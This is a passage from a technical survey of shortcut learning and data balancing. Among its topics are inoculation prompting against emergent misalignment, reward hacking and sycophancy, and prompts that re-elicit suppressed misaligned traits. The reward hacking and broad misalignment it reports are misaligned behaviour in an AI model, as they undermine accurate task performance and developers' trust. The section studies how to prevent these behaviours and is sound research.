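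The pose in the input always matched the pose in the training target, so r was effectively 1. A companion would fail at this ratio in He and colleagues' task because the shortcut fully determines the answer. Pose determines only part of a portrait, so the adapter still has to supply the face. A carrier can therefore absorb a perfectly correlated shortcut if the target contains something the shortcut cannot predict.

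### Prompts that request the unwanted behaviour

For a language model, the carrier can be a sentence in the prompt. In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour, using a prompt that requests that behaviour, then leave out the request at test time. The unwanted behaviour corresponds to the shortcut because it fits the training data but the developers don't want it afterwards.

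In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. The two habits always occurred together in training, so the answers alone could not have shown which one the developers wanted.

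They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. In support of this, a prompt that mentioned writing code but not the fault gave no protection.

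Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs, which is closer to a shortcut in the ordinary sense. Across four settings, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without a substantial loss of the desired skills. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training prevented it more effectively afterwards.

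A later positive result concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models trained with a prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never learned to reward hack. The researchers also trained a model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief, but the training gave no comparable protection against misalignment. Unlike a prompt, the belief stays in the model's weights, so developers cannot remove it at test time.

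### Behaviour tied to the prompt

The prompt may suppress a behaviour only because the prompt is missing at test time. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated and extended seven of the earlier setups. It found that a model can learn to show a trait only when a fixed sentence from training is present, even if the sentence has nothing to do with the trait. In one setup, irrelevant sentences partly or fully suppressed some of the traits that the training data taught.

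In their version of the Spanish and capitals experiment, the fixed prompt suppressed both the wanted and the unwanted habit. Rewording the prompt in many ways during training brought back the wanted habit, but also some of the unwanted one. The same trade-off appeared in most of the other setups. These results come from models weaker than GPT-4.1, with one training run each, so they don't show how much of the original effect this cause explains.

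If the model has tied the behaviour to a prompt, similar prompts may bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that a test prompt about writing code could restore broad misalignment in a model inoculated against it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same problem with prompts that only superficially resembled the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts restored the behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording did. Its evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one model family.

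Developers can reduce the leakage by leaving the request off some examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) used training sets in which 5% of examples lacked the unwanted trait. Giving these examples an ordinary prompt instead of the request preserved more of the wanted trait and reduced leakage on average across six setups, although leakage increased in one. Varying the ordinary prompts reduced average leakage further. The model learns from these examples how to behave when the request is absent, but developers have to identify the examples first.

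Suppressing a wrong answer is easier than teaching the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tests this on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user makes a false claim and the model must reject it and calculate the correct answer. Inoculation prompting rarely led to a real correction, so in this case the model used the shortcut less without learning the rule.

### Removable adapters for language models

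A prompt can supply a behaviour during training only if the model can already produce that behaviour on request. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with a LoRA adapter trained to produce the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter, trained a second one on data containing both the wanted and the unwanted trait, and kept only the second.

They compared three versions of the method against prompting and other techniques in nine setups. The simplest version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than prompting did. Another version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training, but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals were wide, so the average advantage over prompting is uncertain. The simplest version also left fewer and weaker triggers for the unwanted trait, while the version that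 kept the most of the wanted trait left several.

One setup comes closest to showing that a carrier can help a model learn what its developers want. The training answers were in French, enciphered by shifting each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. The researchers wanted the model to answer in French without learning the cipher. The model could not use the cipher on request, so prompting failed. After ordinary training on 5,000 examples, the model's decoded answers contained almost no coherent French, and even with 50,000 examples the quality score was only a little above 0.20.

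With any of the three adapter versions, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. The adapter had separated the language from its encoding, which goes beyond suppressing an unwanted habit. But the model had probably learned French in pretraining and only needed to start using it. A stronger test would use a rule the model had not already learned, and compare training with the carrier against training on the same answers without the cipher.

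## Whether the finding counts against balancing the training data

Balancing the data is simpler than supplying the shortcut separately, and it remains the usual advice. The case for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks learn the shortcut before the true rule.
2. Whatever a network learns first displaces the true rule.
3. Lowering the correlation removes this obstacle.
4. Therefore, balanced data give a network the best chance of learning the true rule.

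The conclusion was false for most of Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks, so either a premise is false for their tasks or the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

### Whether networks learn the shortcut first

The two-layer parity networks did learn the shortcut first at r = 0.9. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, prove that a small image network does the same under certain conditions. In their model, one patch of each image contains the core feature, another contains the shortcut, and the rest is noise. The network learns the shortcut first if

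c³ < s³(2r − 1),

where c and s are the strengths of the core and shortcut signals. At r = 0.9, a shortcut about 8% stronger than the core feature meets this condition. At r = 0.6 it has to be about 71% stronger, and at r = 0.5 no strength is enough. What the network has learned of each feature grows in proportion to its own square, so a small lead soon becomes a large one.

Simulations at r = 0.98 agreed with the theory. When the shortcut was stronger than the core feature, ordinary training produced a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When the core feature was stronger, the network learned it despite the same imbalance.

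The order of learning is less clear when neither feature has a large lead. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) study a case in which the true feature matches the label 75% of the time, while the shortcut matches it 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another. They prove that a model learns both features from the start under ordinary training, but learns the shortcut faster throughout.

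This matters for developers who don't know which examples are counterexamples. Several methods find them by training a network briefly and collecting its mistakes, which works only if the network has learned the shortcut and little else by then. Qiu and colleagues tested two such methods. Both identified the counterexamples well on parity tasks, where networks learned the shortcut first. On staircase tasks, networks learn both features together, and the methods did worse. Of all the examples that were either selected or real counterexamples, fewer than half were both. Giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

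### Whether the shortcut displaces the true rule

The best evidence against displacement comes from retraining the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained on correlated data and retrained only that layer, using held-out examples with groups of equal size. Any improvement therefore had to come from features the networks had already learned. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity faces, and from 65.9% to 74.7% on pairs of sentences where negation words were a shortcut for contradiction.

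*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to test whether worst-group training produces better features. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. Retraining each model's last layer on balanced data changed the scores to 91.1% and 90%, respectively. On every dataset, the specialised methods' advantage shrank to at most one or two points. Most of their original advantage therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features.

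Qiu and colleagues found a likely reason in their own networks, where some hidden units learned the shortcut and others learned the true rule. Retraining the last layer reduced the weight on the shortcut units relative to the other units.

Later work confirms that retraining helps, but shows that it still depends on balanced data. Some earlier experiments had reported gains even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the two sets separately. Their settings on Waterbirds correspond to r from about 0.95 to 0.5. Retraining gave significant gains over ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt performance when the held-out set was less balanced. They attribute the earlier gains to steps that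 indirectly balanced the held-out data, such as weighting poorly classified examples more heavily.

So the evidence against displacement does not count against balancing the training data. It suggests that balance matters more for the last layer than for the features beneath it, at least on these benchmarks.

Pretraining may have supplied many of those features, and some of Kirichenko and colleagues' results show limits to what retraining the last layer can recover. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when an object's texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

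Chen and colleagues found a similar limit for invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises a network if the best final classifier differs between training sets. They prove that, in their theoretical model, the method learns no new features, so it can use only those the network has already learned in ordinary training. On coloured digits, the method's accuracy on shifted data depended heavily on how long ordinary training had lasted.

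Displacement can also be real when a network starts from random weights. Nearly all the one-layer parity networks at r = 0.9 kept relying on the shortcut, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem describes a similar failure at extreme correlations. Chou and Hoang did not retrain the last layers of their unsuccessful networks, so it is unclear whether any of them contained a usable version of the rule.

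### Whether removing the correlation is enough

Deng and colleagues prove that when the training data is balanced (r = 0.5), the gradient towards the shortcut is zero from the start, because the effects of the consistent examples and the counterexamples cancel out.

Balancing the training data helps only if the shortcut was the main obstacle to learning the rule. The two-layer, two-head parity networks trained on balanced data had no shortcut available, yet none of the 30 learned the rule. Parity itself seems to have been the harder problem for them. It is reasonable to assume that a pretrained network classifying birds can learn the rule once the shortcut is removed, but not that a small transformer can learn parity from 0.5% of the possible sequences.

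Exact balance is sometimes not the best setting on real data either. In experiments on sentence pairs, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. They cite earlier work showing that the best mix for this dataset contains more examples from the majority groups. The groups may differ in difficulty and need different numbers of examples, so these results don't show that the correlation taught the network anything.

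Balancing can also reduce the benefit of training when the labels come from another model. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines strong models trained on data that weaker models labelled. If the weak model had learned from balanced data, the strong model improved on it by more when the data it labelled contained more of the minority group. But if the weak model had learned the shortcut, the improvement shrank as that data became more balanced. A likely reason is that a biased model mislabels many counterexamples, so adding them also adds wrong labels.

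Another drawback of balancing is that it discards data. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes an experiment on medical images in which the shortcut was the hospital that supplied them. One class had only 100 images, and 90% of them came from a particular hospital, compared with 10% in the other class. Adding a moderate surplus of images to the larger class raised average accuracy over the groups, but a severe surplus lowered it. The spurious ratio stayed at 0.9 throughout, so the gain came from the extra data, not from a stronger correlation. Balancing the classes by cutting the larger one to 100 images would have removed that gain.

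The method of balancing matters too. Hill and colleagues found that giving the rarer class more weight throughout training led to very poor worst-group accuracy on the celebrity faces. Retraining the last layer of the same network on class-balanced data restored it to about the level of the best class-balanced training.

### What the parity experiment says about the remedies

Chou and Hoang compared training sets of equal size, so the sets at r = 0.9 had only a fifth as many counterexamples as the balanced ones. They describe the chance ratio as the worst setting for their larger networks. Across their four main tasks at a weight decay of 0.1, six of the eight two-layer settings never succeeded at that ratio, and the best succeeded in only 10% of runs.

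This is evidence against aiming for balance when dataset size is fixed. A developer who could collect either set would have done better with the unbalanced one. But most developers start with a correlated dataset and have to decide what to do with it. Chou and Hoang did not run subsampling, reweighting or group DRO, and they say they cannot rank their observation against those methods.

Balancing the r = 0.9 set by subsampling would leave about 1,638 examples of each kind, or 3,276 in all. Since 16,384 balanced sequences were not enough for the two-layer, two-head network, a fifth as many would probably not be enough either. The smaller set would also fit in a single batch, so the network would need four times as many epochs for the same number of updates.

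Reweighting would keep all 16,384 sequences and count each counterexample nine times. At the start of training, its average gradient would match that of balanced data, so it would remove the correlation that seems to have helped. Weighting the same 1,638 counterexamples so heavily could also encourage memorisation.

Group DRO's effect is harder to predict because the weights it gives to groups change during training. As the network picked up the shortcut, the loss on the counterexamples would rise and the method would give them more weight. If Chou and Hoang are right that dominant counterexamples drive the network towards the rule, the extra weight might help. But it might also prevent the network from learning the shortcut, and with it the parity encoding.

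### When to balance

A developer can also change the balance during training. The network could see balanced data throughout, correlated data throughout, correlated data followed by balanced data, or the reverse. Deng and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for methods that roughly correspond to all four schedules:

| Schedule | Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
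| Correlated throughout | Ordinary training | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Balanced throughout | Subsampling | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| Balanced throughout | Group DRO | 86.7% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| Correlated, then balanced | Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Balanced, then correlated | Progressive data expansion | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Subsampling Waterbirds so that the groups are equal throughout training leaves only 224 of the 4,795 pictures, yet worst-group accuracy was almost 17 points higher than with the full set. Average accuracy fell from 97.1% to 89.2%. Balancing can help even when the developer has to guess which examples are counterexamples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8% with a detector that flagged about twice as many examples as it should have. That figure comes from a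 single run.

The **correlated throughout** schedule has the worst scores on all three benchmarks. The evidence for it comes from the parity and remainder tasks, and more weakly from O'Mahony and colleagues' experiment with shapes and positions.

Last-layer retraining is a limited version of training on correlated data and then on balanced data, because it trains only the final layer on the balanced data. The scores in the table also depend on taking the balanced data from a held-out validation set. When the balanced data came from the training set instead, the scores were 90.2%, 80.7% and 58.0%, so there was no gain on the online comments.

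Changing the data for the whole network might help on the parity task. Suppose a network has learned the shortcut at r = 0.9 and gives its answer a probability of 0.9. The average pull towards the true rule is then 0.18 per example. If the data are then balanced, half the examples have a residual of 0.1 and half 0.9, so the pull rises to 0.50, the same as for an untrained network on balanced data. The network would keep whatever it had gained from learning the shortcut, without the usual loss of pull.

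However, the balanced data would also push the network away from the shortcut, with a force of 0.40. If that destroyed the parity encoding before the network could reuse it, the advantage would disappear. Abbe and colleagues found that training on biased lists before the full mixture made parity easier to learn, which is encouraging. But their biased inputs were all relevant to the rule, and the later data still included some biased lists.

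Deng and colleagues designed progressive data expansion to train a network on balanced data first and on data with the spurious correlation later. They start with a warm-up set in which every group is cut to the size of the smallest. They then add a few examples at a time, drawing evenly from the groups until the smaller ones run out, and then only from the largest. They keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

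The method relies partly on momentum, a running average of past gradients that determines each step. After the warm-up, this average should still point towards the core feature and so help the network resist the shortcut as correlated data arrive. In the simulations at r = 0.98, the slow expansion mattered much more than the momentum:

| Training after the warm-up | Momentum kept | Momentum reset |
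|---|---|---|
| Add all the data at once | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Add the data gradually | 93.0% | 92.5% |

On Waterbirds, by contrast, accuracy fell quickly after a reset. Expanding by 10 pictures at a time gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 88.1% for 50 at a time. The learning rate after the warm-up also had to be low.

Most of the learning took place during the warm-up, which alone brought the worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds, 87.8% on the faces and 67.7% on the comments. The expansion then raised it by three to five points. Because the expansion introduced more data as well as a stronger correlation, these gains don't show that the correlation helped. The selected network may also have been trained on only some of the correlated data.

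This schedule looks unsuitable for Chou and Hoang's main task. It requires a network that can learn the true rule from a small balanced set, and their two-layer, two-head networks could not learn it even from a large one. They would probably have done little more than memorise sequences before the correlated phase began.

The table is not a controlled comparison of schedules. Deng and colleagues ran ordinary training, subsampling, group DRO and their own method, but took the figures for last-layer retraining from Kirichenko and colleagues. The methods also use different amounts of data, and last-layer retraining uses labelled validation examples for training, while the others use them only to select a model. None of the studies discussed here trains a whole network on correlated data and then on balanced data of the same size, or compares all four schedules on a task where a correlation is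 known to help.

The parity task would allow such a comparison because researchers can generate as many sequences as they need. Each network could train on 16,384 sequences and then switch to 16,384 new ones at a fixed epoch. Networks on a constant schedule should also receive new sequences at the switch, since otherwise networks on mixed schedules would benefit from more varied data.

### What each side can defend

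A supporter of balancing can reasonably say that the parity result changes little for fine-tuning a pretrained network. Such a network probably has most of the features it needs, and the main danger is that its last layer will rely on the wrong ones. In the benchmark table, every method that uses balanced data beats ordinary training on the worst group, by 6 to 46 points. The parity networks, by contrast, had to learn the rule from scratch, and they usually failed when the data were balanced.

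Someone persuaded by Chou and Hoang can argue more narrowly that the chance ratio should not be the default for a network that has to learn a difficult rule from limited data. If a network trained on balanced data fails even on balanced test data, removing more of the correlation is unlikely to help. It would make sense to try several values of r, or to train on correlated data first and balance it later. Using correlated data is compatible with balancing, since last-layer retraining already uses correlated data to learn the features and balanced data for the final decision.

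Trying several values of r requires enough counterexamples to tell which one works. The parity networks had about 1,638 for training at r = 0.9 and another 2,048 for testing. Waterbirds has only 240 in its training set, and the table of cows and camels has 100. If a developer set aside 50 of those 100 and the network classified 80% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points. The developer could detect only a large effect from changing r, and would have half as many counterexamples left for training.

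At r = 0.99, a set of 1,000 pictures would contain only 10 counterexamples, few enough for a large network to memorise, and a network that relied on the background would still score about 99% on an ordinary held-out test. Leaving the correlation in place is hardest to justify here, because harm is both more likely and harder to detect. Balancing the set by subsampling would leave only 20 pictures, so it is better to collect more counterexamples, even if the set remains far from balanced.
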